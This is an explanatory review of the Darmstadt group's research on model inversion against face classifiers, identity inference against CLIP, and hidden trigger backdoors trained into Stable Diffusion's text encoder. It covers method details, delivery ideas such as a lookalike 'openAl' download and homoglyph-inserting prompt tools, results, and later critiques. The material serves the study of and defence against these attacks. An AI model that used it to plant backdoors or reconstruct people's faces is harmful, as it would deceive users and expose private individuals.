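# Privacy attacks and backdoors in image models: the work of Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting at TU Darmstadt

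## What did the Darmstadt group attack, and what does each attack need?

A privacy attack on a machine learning model extracts information about its training data, such as what a person in the training photos looks like. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has built into a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as one unusual character. Both have wider effects when they involve a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that many applications reuse as a component, because those applications inherit the flaw.

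From 2022 on, Lukas Struppek, Dominik Hintersdorf and Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt, with several co-authors, published privacy attacks and backdoor attacks on image models.

### The group, its papers and its funding

Kersting heads the university's Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Lab and, according to the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), one of DFKI's departments in Darmstadt. Struppek and Hintersdorf wrote the papers as doctoral students in the lab and finished their doctorates in 2025. Hintersdorf has stayed in Darmstadt, where the lab's website lists him as a senior research scientist at DFKI and a researcher at the university. According to Struppek's home page, Struppek also worked at DFKI before moving in November 2025 to FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, to work on the robustness of large language models.

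*Plug & Play Attacks* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022), the earliest of the three papers, presented a model inversion attack, which builds synthetic images showing the features a classifier associates with a class. In face recognition, each class is one person. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2022. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) showed how to hide backdoors in the part of an image generator that processes the prompt. It was presented at the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV) in 2023. *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2022) introduced the identity inference attack, which tests whether any captioned photos of a given person were in a model's training data. The Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published it in 2024, but a preprint had circulated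 since 2022 under the title *CLIPping Privacy*.

All three papers acknowledge funding from KISTRA, a German research ministry project on using AI to detect crimes early, which ran from July 2020 to December 2023. The project's purpose explains much of the choice of subject. In *Abschlussbericht*, the project's final report, Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting (2024) point out that police software of this kind will sometimes have to learn from sensitive data. The Darmstadt team had to find out whether a trained model would reveal such data. It developed the Plug and Play attacks with ZITiS, the federal agency that supplies German security authorities with technical tools. The team added the backdoor work to the plan because multimodal and generative models had become so prominent during the project. The CLIP paper had further funding from the state of Hesse, DFKI and the cybersecurity centre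 ATHENE.

### Classifiers, GANs, CLIP and Stable Diffusion

A classifier sorts an input into one of a fixed set of classes. A company might train one to recognise three employees, Anna, Ben and Carla. For each photo, the network computes a raw number per person, called a logit. The softmax function then raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all three. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become prediction scores of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the classifier's answer is Anna. The classifier stores no picture of Anna, but its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, must capture something that distinguishes her face from the other two. A model inversion attack works backwards from this information.

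A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called the latent vector, into an image, and the discriminator tries to tell the generator's images from real ones. After training, the generator is used alone. If it was trained on portraits, it produces faces of people who do not exist. Slightly changing a few numbers in the latent vector produces a similar face, perhaps with darker hair. An attacker can therefore adjust the numbers until the face has the features they want.

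CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, links pictures and words. It is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, and each converts its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the picture or the sentence. OpenAI trained the pair on about 400 million images with their captions from the internet. Training pulls the embeddings of an image and its own caption together and pushes the image away from the other captions in the same batch. The measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings a and b and ignores their length:

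cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. A photo has the embedding (3, 4), the caption "a photo of a dog" has (4, 3), and "a photo of a bus" has (4, −3). The similarity between the photo and the dog caption is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and between the photo and the bus caption it is (12 − 12) / 25 = 0. CLIP scales these similarities and applies softmax to them, so it can classify images into any classes a user writes down, without further training. The identity inference attack uses people's names as the classes.

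Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights became public in 2022, uses only CLIP's text encoder. When a user types "a boat on a lake", the encoder puts the prompt in lower case, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), pads the sequence to a fixed length and turns it into an embedding. A second network, the diffusion model, starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step. The embedding enters the diffusion model through cross-attention layers and steers every step towards boats and lakes. A decoder then converts the result into pixels. With the same starting noise, the prompt "a train in the snow" produces a different picture only because its embedding is different. The diffusion model receives the embedding but not the words, so anyone who controls the text encoder can determine how the rest of the system interprets a prompt.

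### What each attacker must have

Security researchers describe an attack by its threat model, which covers what the attacker can access, knows beforehand and wants. The main distinction in access is between white-box and closed-box. With white-box access, the attacker can read the model's weights and compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change each score. With closed-box access, often called black-box, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs.

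| | Plug and Play attack | Text encoder backdoor | Identity inference attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | An image classifier, mainly for faces | CLIP's text encoder, as used in Stable Diffusion | CLIP or a similar image-text model |
| Access | White-box, with unlimited queries | Weights of the clean encoder, and a way to pass an altered copy to victims | Closed-box, with unlimited queries |
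| Prior knowledge | A GAN for the same kind of image; the rough style and size of the training photos; no identities | A modest collection of English text; nothing about the victim's software or the encoder's original training data | The person's name and some photos of them |
| Gain | Synthetic images with the features of a person in the training data | Control over the picture whenever the trigger is in the prompt | A yes or no: captioned photos of this person were in the training data |
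| Who is harmed | People whose photos trained the classifier | Users who receive offensive or biased pictures, groups that the pictures demean, and the model's provider | The person in the photos, if somebody else runs the test |

White-box access is a strong requirement, which Struppek and colleagues justify by pointing to leaks, hacks and dishonest cloud providers. They give the example of a phone that its owner unlocks by face. If the recognition model leaks without any information about the owner, an attacker could try to recover the owner's appearance from the weights alone. This example does not closely match the experiments, in which the target models chose among hundreds of people, because face unlocking usually compares embeddings and has no list of classes. Hintersdorf and colleagues say in the KISTRA report that the attack can be extended to models that learn by similarity, and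 cite a 2024 study in which other researchers adapted it.

The backdoor has modest technical requirements but is awkward to deploy. Anyone can download CLIP's text encoder, and most applications use it unchanged, so the attacker need not worry that later training will remove the backdoor. However, a victim must install the altered copy, and the trigger must get into a prompt. Struppek and colleagues suggest distributing the copy through malicious code repositories or a download address that imitates a trusted one. Slides from Struppek's doctoral defence give the example of a line of code that loads the encoder from "openAl", where the last letter is a lowercase L. To insert the trigger, the attacker could offer a tool that promises to improve prompts but adds a homoglyph, a character that looks like another but has a different code, such as a Cyrillic o for a Latin one. Both steps are plausible,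 but the experiments tested the altered encoder and not the deception of real users.

Identity inference has the lightest requirements of the three attacks. The attacker needs the person's name and photos, which many people have put online themselves, and closed-box access to the model, which an ordinary programming interface can provide. The interface must accept the attacker's own images with a list of possible captions and return the best match. A service that only generates images from prompts doesn't offer this comparison, even if it contains CLIP's text encoder. Identity inference is also the only one of the three attacks that the people in the photos have a reason to run. Hintersdorf and colleagues propose that people use it to find out whether a company trained on their photos without consent, and then demand deletion under European data protection law.

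### Which attack has an image generator as its victim?

In Plug and Play attacks, the leak is in the classifier, not in the image generator that produces the faces. The attacker supplies the generator, a GAN that can be downloaded and need not have been trained on any photo of the victim. The GAN can generate realistic faces, and the attacker uses the classifier's scores to determine which face to generate. In the defence slides *Understanding and Mitigating Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Struppek (2025) places model inversion under generative AI "as an adversarial tool" and backdoors under the trustworthiness of text-to-image systems.

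Only the backdoor work attacks an image generator. The attacker retrains the text encoder and leaves the diffusion model and the image decoder unchanged. The victim loses control over the output, but no private data leak. Identity inference generates no images, but like the backdoor work, it targets CLIP, a foundation model, whereas the face classifiers in the Plug and Play experiments were specialised models for a fixed list of people.

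### The case for and against open weights

Published weights play a part in all this work. In *Balancing Transparency and Risk*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting (2023) survey attacks on open-source models, meaning models whose trained weights anyone can download, usually along with the training code. They grant that every attack in the survey also works to some extent against models whose owners keep them private, but they claim that access to the weights and architecture makes the attacker's job easier.

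Access to a model's weights helps with each attack in a different way. Model inversion usually relies on gradients, which an attacker can compute from the weights. Membership inference tests whether a particular data point was in the training data. An attacker with the weights can inspect the network's inner layers for this, while an outsider sees only the final output. An attacker who wants to fool a deployed system with a subtly altered image can perfect the image on a local copy first. Publishing the weights also has a lasting effect on privacy. A person can have a photo removed from a website, but models already trained on it still carry information about it, and anyone with a copy of the weights can keep probing for it.

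The same access helps users. Outside researchers can look for flaws that the publisher missed and test defences on current models. A developer who adapts a finished model needs less data than one who starts from nothing, so fewer private records are used. Privacy attacks can also help the people whose data are at risk. The survey cites the picture agency Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI, one of the companies behind Stable Diffusion, as a case where such an attack might prove unauthorised training. Hintersdorf and colleagues conclude that the benefits of openness outweigh the drawbacks, above all for large language models and image generators.

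This is a judgement, since the survey compares considerations without estimating how often any of the harms occur. It also notes that many publishers release weights but not training data, which weakens the case for transparency because users cannot check whether somebody has poisoned the data.

The group's own research methods provide better support. To score the identity inference attack, the researchers had to know who was in the training data. OpenAI has not released the data behind the original CLIP, so Hintersdorf and colleagues used openly available versions trained on LAION-400M, a public collection whose 400 million captions they could search for names. Struppek and colleagues ran their backdoor experiments on Stable Diffusion v1.4 because other generators of similar quality were closed or available only through an interface.

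Keeping a model's weights secret would also protect against only some of these attacks. Without the weights, an attacker cannot run a Plug and Play attack as published or alter the encoder to add a backdoor. Identity inference needs neither weights nor gradients, so a company that keeps its image-text model's weights private but sells access to the model still exposes the people in its training data to this attack.

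## Can a face be reconstructed from a model trained to recognise it?

A face can sometimes be reconstructed from a model trained to recognise it, but researchers disagree about how often. In 2022, Plug and Play attacks on face classifiers seemed to succeed more than nine times in ten. Later work found that the usual scoring method counts many wrong faces as successes, but it also found that a better-tuned attack recovers more than the original did.

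### The attack step by step

Struppek and colleagues mainly used StyleGAN2, a public GAN with two parts. The first turns the random latent vector into an intermediate vector, w, and the second draws the image from w. The attack adjusts w, because there it can change one feature, such as hair colour, with less effect on the others. To reconstruct one person, the attacker takes three steps:

1. Draw about 2,000 random latent vectors, generate a face from each, and run every face and its mirror image through the target model. Keep the 200 vectors whose faces score highest for the target person.
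2. Optimise these 200 vectors, typically for 50 rounds. In each round the GAN draws the face, the attack crops and resizes it to suit the target model and then cuts out a random portion, and the target model scores the result. The gradient shows how to change w to improve the score.
3. Apply 100 stronger random transformations to each finished image, average the scores, and keep the 50 images with the highest averages.

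The second step solves this problem:

minimise over w: L(M(T(G(w))), c)

G is the part of the GAN that generates the image, T the transformations, M the target model and c the target person. L is a loss function that is small when M classifies the image as c with high confidence.

The transformations guard against images that fool the classifier. Struppek and colleagues show three reconstructions that all scored close to 1 for the same person but had little in common with that person or with each other. Under random transformations, these images' scores dropped to nearly 0, while images that showed the right features kept their high scores.

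### Why the attack uses the Poincaré loss

Earlier attacks used cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the target person's score. Its gradient with respect to that person's logit is the score minus the target value:

y_c − t_c, with t_c = 1

As the score nears 1, the gradient nears 0 and the face stops changing. This happens too early, because a classifier can give a score near 1 to a face that still has the wrong nose or hair. The result then depends heavily on the random face the attack started from.

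The Poincaré loss replaces cross-entropy with a distance from hyperbolic geometry, in which distances grow without limit towards the edge of a ball:

d(u, v) = arcosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)))

Here u is the list of logits divided by the sum of their absolute values. The target v has 0.9999 for the right person and 0 for everyone else. The value is 0.9999 rather than 1 because a 1 would put v on the edge, infinitely far away.

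In the example of Anna, Ben and Carla, the logits were 2, 1 and 0. If the attack raises only Anna's logit, the gradients with respect to it change as follows:

| Anna's logit | Anna's score | Cross-entropy gradient | Poincaré gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | −0.33 | −0.50 |
| 5 | 0.976 | −0.024 | −0.20 |
| 8 | 0.999 | −0.001 | −0.13 |

The cross-entropy gradient shrinks about 270-fold, while the Poincaré gradient shrinks only fourfold. Part of the difference comes from how the logits are scaled. At a logit of 8, softmax gives Anna a probability of 0.999, but her share of the logits is only 8/9, or 0.89, so it has more room to rise.

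### What the attack achieved in 2022

To score the attack, Struppek and colleagues trained a second classifier, the evaluation model, on the same private photos as the target model. Attack accuracy is the share of reconstructions that the evaluation model assigns to the intended person. The photos came from FaceScrub, which covers 530 actors and actresses, and CelebA, another collection of celebrity photos.

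The attack reached 88.5% against a ResNet-18 classifier trained on FaceScrub. The best earlier method, by Wang and colleagues (2021), reached 61.6% with the same GAN, and two others reached 13.1% and 5.7%. The earlier methods were at a disadvantage because their developers had tested them on small images and with GANs trained on photos much like the target's. The new attack was also faster, producing 200 images in about five minutes on one graphics processor, whereas the method of Wang and colleagues needed at least 35 minutes of preparation for each person.

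Attack accuracy against a larger classifier, ResNeSt-101, was 94.0% with a downloaded GAN trained on Flickr photos, and still 75.0% with a GAN trained on faces in works of art. Accuracy was lower on CelebA, at 83.0% and 37.1% respectively.

Struppek and colleagues then removed or changed one component at a time in the attack that had reached 94.0%. Replacing the Poincaré loss with cross-entropy lowered the result to 76.0%, and omitting the final selection lowered it to 80.5%. Omitting the first selection lowered it only to 90.3%, and omitting the random cropping only to 92.5%. With BigGAN, an older type of GAN that produced poorer faces, the attack reached 57.7%.

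In 2022 the group left open whether model inversion could work without white-box access.

### Label smoothing as a risk and a defence

The developer of a classifier can make this attack easier or harder without intending to. For a photo of Anna, training normally sets the target values (1, 0, 0). Label smoothing, a common way to curb overconfidence, mixes them with a uniform distribution:

smoothed label = (1 − α) · label + α / C

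C is the number of classes. With three classes, the label becomes (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) when α = 0.3 and (1.2, −0.1, −0.1) when α = −0.3. No score can reach 1.2, so training keeps raising Anna's logit no matter how confident the classifier already is.

In *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (2023), Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting attacked classifiers trained with both kinds of label. Positive smoothing (α = 0.1) raised attack accuracy against a ResNet-152 from 81.8% to 92.9% on CelebA, and from 94.3% to 95.2% on FaceScrub. The effect was larger when photos were scarce. With ten photos per person on FaceScrub, attack accuracy rose from 42.6% to 60.4%.

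A small experiment with points on a plane suggests why. The classifier trained with positive smoothing was confident only near its training points, so an attack optimised for high confidence ended at a distance of 0.65 from one of them, compared with 3.23 for a classifier trained with ordinary labels.

However, positive smoothing also made the classifiers more accurate, and a classifier that recognises people better can reveal more about them. When Struppek and colleagues stopped training early so that the FaceScrub classifiers had similar test accuracy, the attack did slightly worse with positive smoothing (87.2%) than without it (89.7%). They attribute this to the smoothed classifier being trained for only four rounds. The finding therefore holds for classifiers trained normally, but it is less clear that smoothing itself causes the leak.

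Negative smoothing (α = −0.05) had a much larger effect. On FaceScrub, it cut attack accuracy from 94.3% to 14.3%, while the classifier's test accuracy fell only from 94.9% to 91.5%. The lost test accuracy does not explain the protection, because attack accuracy was 89.7% against an unsmoothed classifier with similar test accuracy.

The defence works mainly by disrupting the attack's optimisation. The gradient pointed in much the same direction from one round to the next when the attack targeted an ordinary classifier, but it kept changing direction, sometimes reversing, when the target was a classifier trained with negative label smoothing, so the attack made little progress.

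One of the group's own tests suggests that negative smoothing only makes a classifier harder to search and doesn't reduce the information it holds about faces. In an experiment with small images, the group ran an attack by Kahla and colleagues (2022) that uses only the classifier's final answer, without scores or gradients. It reached 49.0% against an ordinary classifier and 48.7% against a negatively smoothed one. The test also shows that model inversion is possible with closed-box access, at least at low resolution.

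### How many reconstructions show the right person?

Every attack accuracy given so far depends on an evaluation model. In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, accepted for the CVPR 2026 Findings track, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) replaced that model with Gemini 2.0, which processes both images and text. They showed Gemini each reconstruction next to four real photos of the target and asked whether it was the same person. For the Plug and Play attack on a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub, attack accuracy was 91.4% when measured with the evaluation model and 28.4% when measured with Gemini.

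Ho and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 90.1% for this attack, meaning that the evaluation model accepted 90.1% of the images Gemini rejected. The share of accepted images that were wrong is lower. Out of 1,000 reconstructions, Gemini would accept about 284 and reject 716. The evaluation model would accept 268 of the first group and 645 of the second, so about 71% of the images it accepted would be wrong by Gemini's standard.

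Ho and colleagues attribute the errors to adversarial features, patterns that influence a classifier without making the face look like the target. Such patterns often also influence other classifiers trained on the same data for the same task, as evaluation models are. As a control, they paired ordinary photos of strangers with random FaceScrub identities, and the evaluation model accepted only 0.9% of these pairs. This shows that the reconstructions are unusual, but not that the patterns are meaningless, because the evaluation model could also accept a reconstruction with the right jaw and the wrong eyes that Gemini would reject.

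Gemini makes mistakes too. On real FaceScrub photos, it recognised 93.8% of matching pairs and wrongly accepted 4.4% of non-matching pairs. Ho and colleagues also compared its judgements of reconstructions with those of people, using 215 images on which at least three of four human judges agreed. Gemini accepted 95.2% of the images that people had accepted, but also 22.9% of those they had rejected. The paper gives this last figure as 15.1% in another table and doesn't explain the difference.

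These errors make Gemini accept too many reconstructions, so they cannot explain its low figure. If the same error rates applied to the ResNet-18 attack, people would accept between 8% and 17% of its images. This estimate is rough because the 215 images came from several attacks and excluded disputed cases. The evaluation model also seems more accurate than Gemini's verdicts suggest, because it accepted 43.7% of the images that people had rejected, not 90%. The old scores are clearly too high, but it is uncertain by how much.

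The result with the art-trained GAN looks especially doubtful. Ho and colleagues did not re-score that attack, but when they re-scored IF-GMI, a later attack that used a GAN trained on the same art collection, its accuracy fell from 72.5% to 1.6%. Negative smoothing still helps when Gemini does the scoring, though by less. On a ResNet-101, it lowered the share of correct faces from 28.7% to 10.5% by Gemini's scoring, and from 84.7% to 16.6% by the evaluation model's.

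All these figures are percentages of images, not people. A rate of 28% could mean that every person appears in about 14 of their 50 images, or that some people are fully exposed and others not at all. The attacker also has no photos to compare the images with, so cannot easily tell the good ones from the bad.

### What a more determined attacker recovers

Ho and colleagues re-scored images from existing attacks, while Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) changed the attack in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*. They replaced the Poincaré loss with cross-entropy, either plain or with negative label smoothing, and made the optimisation steps ten times larger. Attack accuracy against a ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub with negative label smoothing rose from 10.5% to 69.2%.

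The Darmstadt group had looked for such a weakness in 2023, when Struppek and colleagues tried six changes to the attack, one at a time. Larger steps alone raised its accuracy from 14.3% to 19.4%, and plain cross-entropy alone raised it to 23.6%. Smith and colleagues combined these two changes and reached 46.7%. Negatively smoothed cross-entropy with larger steps gave the 69.2%.

The defence failed more in some settings than in others. On CelebA, the standard attack already reached 34.0% against the negatively smoothed ResNet-152, and the changes added only two points.

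Smith and colleagues also scored the images with a second evaluation model, which they had made robust through adversarial training, or training on images with small alterations designed to fool the model. The model learns to rely on features that survive these alterations, which tend to be visible ones like the shape of a face. The table gives attack accuracy for three ResNet-152 classifiers trained on FaceScrub. The adapted attack uses negatively smoothed cross-entropy and larger steps.

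| Target model | Attack | Usual evaluation model | Robust evaluation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Standard | 82.3% | 46.3% |
| No defence | Adapted | 96.9% | 76.4% |
| Negative smoothing | Standard | 10.5% | 6.9% |
| Negative smoothing | Adapted | 69.2% | 47.6% |
| Strong adversarial training | Standard | 43.0% | 90.1% |
| Strong adversarial training | Adapted | 63.2% | 94.2% |

Results for the undefended classifier show that both critiques can be right. Far fewer of the standard attack's images pass under the robust evaluation model, which is consistent with the criticism that the usual method scores attacks too highly. But the adapted attack produces better images and scores higher under both evaluation models. Gemini's 28.4% is therefore an estimate of what one version of the attack revealed, and a more determined attacker may recover more.

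Smith and colleagues did not show their images to people or to a multimodal model, so it is unknown how many a person would recognise. They used FaceNet, a face-recognition network trained on other data, to measure how close the reconstructions were to real photos. Against negative smoothing, the adapted attack reduced the distance from 1.22 to 0.80, about the same as the standard attack achieves against an undefended classifier (0.81). The improvement is therefore unlikely to come only from fooling the evaluation model more effectively.

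The results also weaken the case for the Poincaré loss. The group was right in 2022 that plain cross-entropy stalls near a score of 1, but they compared the two losses at only one step size. With larger steps, plain cross-entropy roughly matched the Poincaré loss against undefended classifiers, winning once, tying once and losing twice across two datasets and two network types. Negatively smoothed cross-entropy, a simpler remedy for vanishing gradients, won all four comparisons. With 530 people and α = −0.05, its target value is about 1.05, so at a score of 0.999 the gradient is still −0.05, instead of −0.001 with plain cross-entropy. Smith and colleagues changed the loss and the step size together, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the gain.

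These settings also don't suit every attack. When applied to IF-GMI, they improved attack accuracy against only three of the 13 classifiers. One of the three was trained with negative smoothing, and accuracy against it rose from 8.7% to 53.2%. Against an undefended classifier, accuracy fell from 97.6% to 90.8% at best.

### Privacy and adversarial robustness

Negative smoothing also seemed to make a classifier adversarially robust, meaning that small, deliberate alterations to a photo do not change its answer. Struppek and colleagues reported that a simple attack fooled the ordinary FaceScrub classifier 96.1% of the time and the negatively smoothed one only 13.4%. But a stronger attack, designed to produce a particular wrong answer, still succeeded against the negatively smoothed classifier 98.5% of the time. Smith and colleagues later used AutoAttack, a demanding combination of four attacks,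 with alterations of about the same size, and neither the negatively smoothed classifier nor the undefended one got any photo right. The apparent robustness of negative smoothing, like much of its apparent privacy, probably came from gradients that simple attacks could not follow.

Smith and colleagues argue that there is a trade-off between privacy and robustness. A robust classifier relies on visible features, so its gradients reflect eyes, noses and mouths and can guide a GAN towards a recognisable face. A less robust classifier relies more on patterns that people cannot see, which are of little use for reconstructing a face.

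To test this, they used 16 classifiers to fit a statistical model that predicts leakage from a classifier's accuracy and robustness. They then tried it on 32 others, including some with types of defence absent from the first group. With the standard attack and the usual evaluation model, the fit on the new classifiers was moderate (a pseudo-R² of 0.60, where 1 is perfect). It rose to 0.74 with adapted attacks and the robust evaluation model. In a separate test on FaceScrub, a classifier trained to be fragile leaked only 5.8% even under the strongest attack. All eight practical defences that they tried with ResNet-152 on this dataset leaked at least 45.9%.

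The evidence that adversarial training itself exposes more faces is weaker. The standard attack did far better against the strongly trained classifier than against the undefended one when scored with the robust evaluation model, but far worse when scored with the usual evaluation model. Each evaluation model may give higher scores to reconstructions from classifiers that rely on the same features. Results measured with FaceNet, which has no such tie, are mixed. Under the standard attack, mild adversarial training brought the reconstructions closer to the real faces (a distance of 0.76, against 0.81 without a defence), and strong adversarial training moved them slightly further away (0.85).

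## Can a tampered text encoder control what an image generator draws?

### From a biased character to a backdoor

The backdoor work grew out of an observation about untampered models. In *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2022), Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues gave OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 the prompt "A photo of an actress" and received pictures of women from various backgrounds. When they replaced the "o" in "of" with a similar-looking Korean, Oriya (Indian) or Arabic character, the faces, clothes and jewellery followed stereotypes of the matching culture. Stable Diffusion behaved the same way.

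To measure the effect, the group generated images from short prompts such as "A small town", with and without an added foreign character. A separate CLIP model compared each image with a caption that named the expected culture, such as "A small Greek town" for a Greek omicron. If the character raises the similarity from 0.20 to 0.25, the "relative bias" is 25%. Struppek and colleagues traced the effect to the text encoder, which had learned to link scripts with cultures from its training captions. They proposed retraining the encoder to make it robust to such characters.

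An attacker can also retrain the encoder to give a character in the prompt a meaning of the attacker's choice. In *Rickrolling the Artist*, the victim unknowingly installs the attacker's encoder in a clean copy of Stable Diffusion, whose diffusion model has already learned to draw from the original encoder's embeddings. The altered encoder must therefore produce the attacker's chosen embedding when the trigger character appears, and otherwise stay close enough to the original that the victim notices nothing.

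### How the encoder learns the trigger

Struppek and colleagues start with two identical copies of the clean encoder. They keep one, the teacher, fixed and train the other, the student, to become the tampered encoder.

Suppose the trigger is a Cyrillic o and the target is "A photo of Rick Astley dancing". The teacher turns the target into an embedding. The student receives an unrelated caption, such as "a boat on a lake", with each Latin o replaced by a Cyrillic one, and training adjusts the student until its embedding points in nearly the same direction as the teacher's. Because the captions vary and have little in common except the Cyrillic o, the student comes to associate the target with that character. At the same time, training keeps the student's embeddings of ordinary captions close to the teacher's.

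Each of the two aims has its own loss:

L_backdoor = average over captions v of d(E(y), Ẽ(v ⊕ t))

L_utility = average over captions w of d(E(w), Ẽ(w))

L = L_utility + β · L_backdoor

E is the teacher, Ẽ the student, y the target prompt, and v ⊕ t a caption with the trigger t inserted. The distance d is the negative cosine similarity, so it is lowest when two embeddings point the same way. The weight β balances the two losses. Triggered captions matched the target almost perfectly (a similarity of 0.99) when the utility loss was removed, but the encoder became useless for everything else. Removing the backdoor loss instead meant the trigger no longer produced this match. Between these extremes, the method worked over a wide range of β.

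This method produces a backdoor that replaces the whole prompt, so a user who asks for a boat gets a picture of Rick Astley. A second type of backdoor adds an attribute without changing the rest of the picture. To train it, the teacher receives the same caption as the student, except that the attribute replaces the word containing the trigger. A Cyrillic a in an extra keyword can then turn any picture into a black-and-white photo or a painting in the style of Van Gogh.

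Triggers can also be emojis or ordinary words. In one example, the group tied the word "male" to additional attributes, and in another they made politicians' names produce images of other people. With an ordinary word as the trigger, the attacker doesn't need a tool that alters prompts, because users will type the word themselves. Such a backdoor could also add a bias too subtle for users to recognise as tampering.

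### How well the backdoor worked

The group tested the attack on Stable Diffusion v1.4. Adding one backdoor took about 100 seconds on a single graphics processor. The table compares the clean encoder with the average of five tampered ones, each with a different whole-prompt target.

| Measure | Clean encoder | Encoder with one backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of triggered prompts to the target prompt | 0.22 | 0.89 |
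| Similarity of ordinary prompts to the clean encoder's embeddings | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet accuracy | 69.8% | 69.2% |
| FID (lower is better) | 17.05 | 17.54 |

The last three rows concern normal behaviour. For ImageNet accuracy, the text encoder is used with CLIP's clean image encoder to sort photos into 1,000 everyday categories. This sorting fails if the embeddings of the category names have moved. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones.

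The generated images confirmed the embedding results. A clean CLIP model measured an average similarity of 0.308 between images generated from triggered prompts and the attacker's target prompts. Entering the target prompts directly into a clean Stable Diffusion gave 0.303, although that figure covers a larger set of prompts.

One encoder can hold many backdoors, each with its own trigger. With 32 whole-prompt backdoors, ImageNet accuracy fell slightly and the backdoors became somewhat weaker, but the triggered images still showed their targets. Even 32 attribute backdoors hardly affected any of the measures. The group also put an encoder with 32 backdoors into an image search tool without further changes. They searched for "A boat on a lake, oil painting" 32 times, each with a different trigger character, and the tool returned pictures close to the attacker's targets.

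The attack sometimes fails. Parts of the original prompt can still appear in the picture, especially when the trigger is in an added keyword, and some prompts need more than one altered character. Attributes don't always appear on subjects with a distinctive look, such as the actor Steve Carell.

Struppek and colleagues gave no success rate, because an image can match a target more or less closely. Later studies did, but their results differ. In *Tuning Just Enough*, Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran the whole-prompt attack on Stable Diffusion v1.5, and it succeeded 98% of the time. In *PEPPER*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured success rates of 94% to 100% on short prompts, but only 50% to 67% on longer, more realistic captions. They suggest that a trigger has less influence in a longer prompt. However, Chen and colleagues also used full captions, so length cannot be the whole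 explanation. The two studies also used different trigger characters and different automatic judges, and Chew and colleagues describe the attack as one that changes only part of the image.

### Are ordinary prompts really unaffected?

ImageNet accuracy and FID average over a wide range of subjects, so a tampered encoder could do well on both and still fail on the few prompts that resemble the attacker's target. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, looked for this kind of damage in Stable Diffusion v1.4. They used the Darmstadt method to add attribute backdoors for a black-and-white style, a blurry style and a dog, and then tested prompts without a trigger.

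For each style, they combined 20 subjects with six phrases related to the target, such as "grayscale photo", and compared these 120 prompts with 120 that used neutral phrases such as "studio photo". Their drift score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the clean and tampered encoders' embeddings of the same prompt. With the black-and-white backdoor, average drift was 9.43 times as high for the related prompts as for the neutral ones. The ratio was 3.17 with the blurry backdoor and 1.50 with the dog backdoor.

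These ratios may overstate the damage, because the results for neutral prompts barely changed. The generated images are better evidence. With the black-and-white backdoor, "a black and white photo of a cat" could produce a colour image. Images for the related prompts also matched their prompts less well than before, a significantly larger change than for neutral prompts (p < 0.001).

The dog backdoor had no significant effect of this kind (p = 0.83). Chen and Zhu still report severe failures for a minority of dog prompts, but their figures barely support this. In the worst-affected 5% of prompts, the match between prompt and image fell by at least 0.026 for dog-related prompts and 0.023 for unrelated ones. In the worst 1%, the unrelated prompts did slightly worse.

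Chen and Zhu attribute the drift to the conflict between the two losses. The backdoor loss pulls triggered captions towards the target's embedding, while the utility loss holds ordinary captions in place. The target hardly moves, but the embeddings around it shift to make room. The group's claim that clean prompts behave normally therefore holds for most prompts but not for those close to a target style. Chen and Zhu tested only attribute backdoors, so it is unknown whether whole-prompt backdoors cause similar drift. A victim would struggle to use the drift as a warning sign, because finding it requires a good guess at the attacker's target.

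### Using a backdoor to erase a concept

The same technique can make an image generator safer. Struppek and colleagues chose words associated with nudity as triggers and an empty string as the attribute. The retrained encoder then ignores those words in a prompt, and Stable Diffusion draws the rest of the prompt. They propose doing the same for violence, propaganda or people's names.

The protection covers only the chosen words. A prompt about taking a shower could still produce a naked person, because the unchanged diffusion model can still draw one. The evidence consists of example images, so it doesn't show how often explicit pictures get through. Since the original encoder is public, anyone who runs the generator on their own computer can put it back.

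### Do newer generators resist the attack?

In 2022 the group had tested only Stable Diffusion with CLIP, but expected other generators to be just as vulnerable. Newer systems often combine several text encoders, so a clean encoder might outweigh a tampered one. Chen and colleagues, from a different group at TU Darmstadt, examined this with Stable Diffusion 3, which has two CLIP encoders of different sizes and a much larger language model, T5-XXL. They used the first group's method to train a backdoor into each encoder separately, again with a Cyrillic o as the trigger, and then tried the tampered encoders in different combinations.

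| What the trigger changes | Tampered encoders | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | Both CLIP encoders | 70% |
| Whole picture | All three | about 98% |
| One object, such as a dog becoming a cat | Larger CLIP encoder only | 100% |
| Style | Both CLIP encoders | about 100% |
| Action, such as pointing becoming touching | Both CLIP encoders | 76% |

Extra encoders therefore help against an attacker who wants to replace the whole picture, because the victim would have to install several tampered files. They don't protect against an object swap, which needs only one tampered file. Tampering with all three encoders did not raise the success rate for actions above 76%, which suggests that the diffusion model itself has more influence on how people and objects interact.

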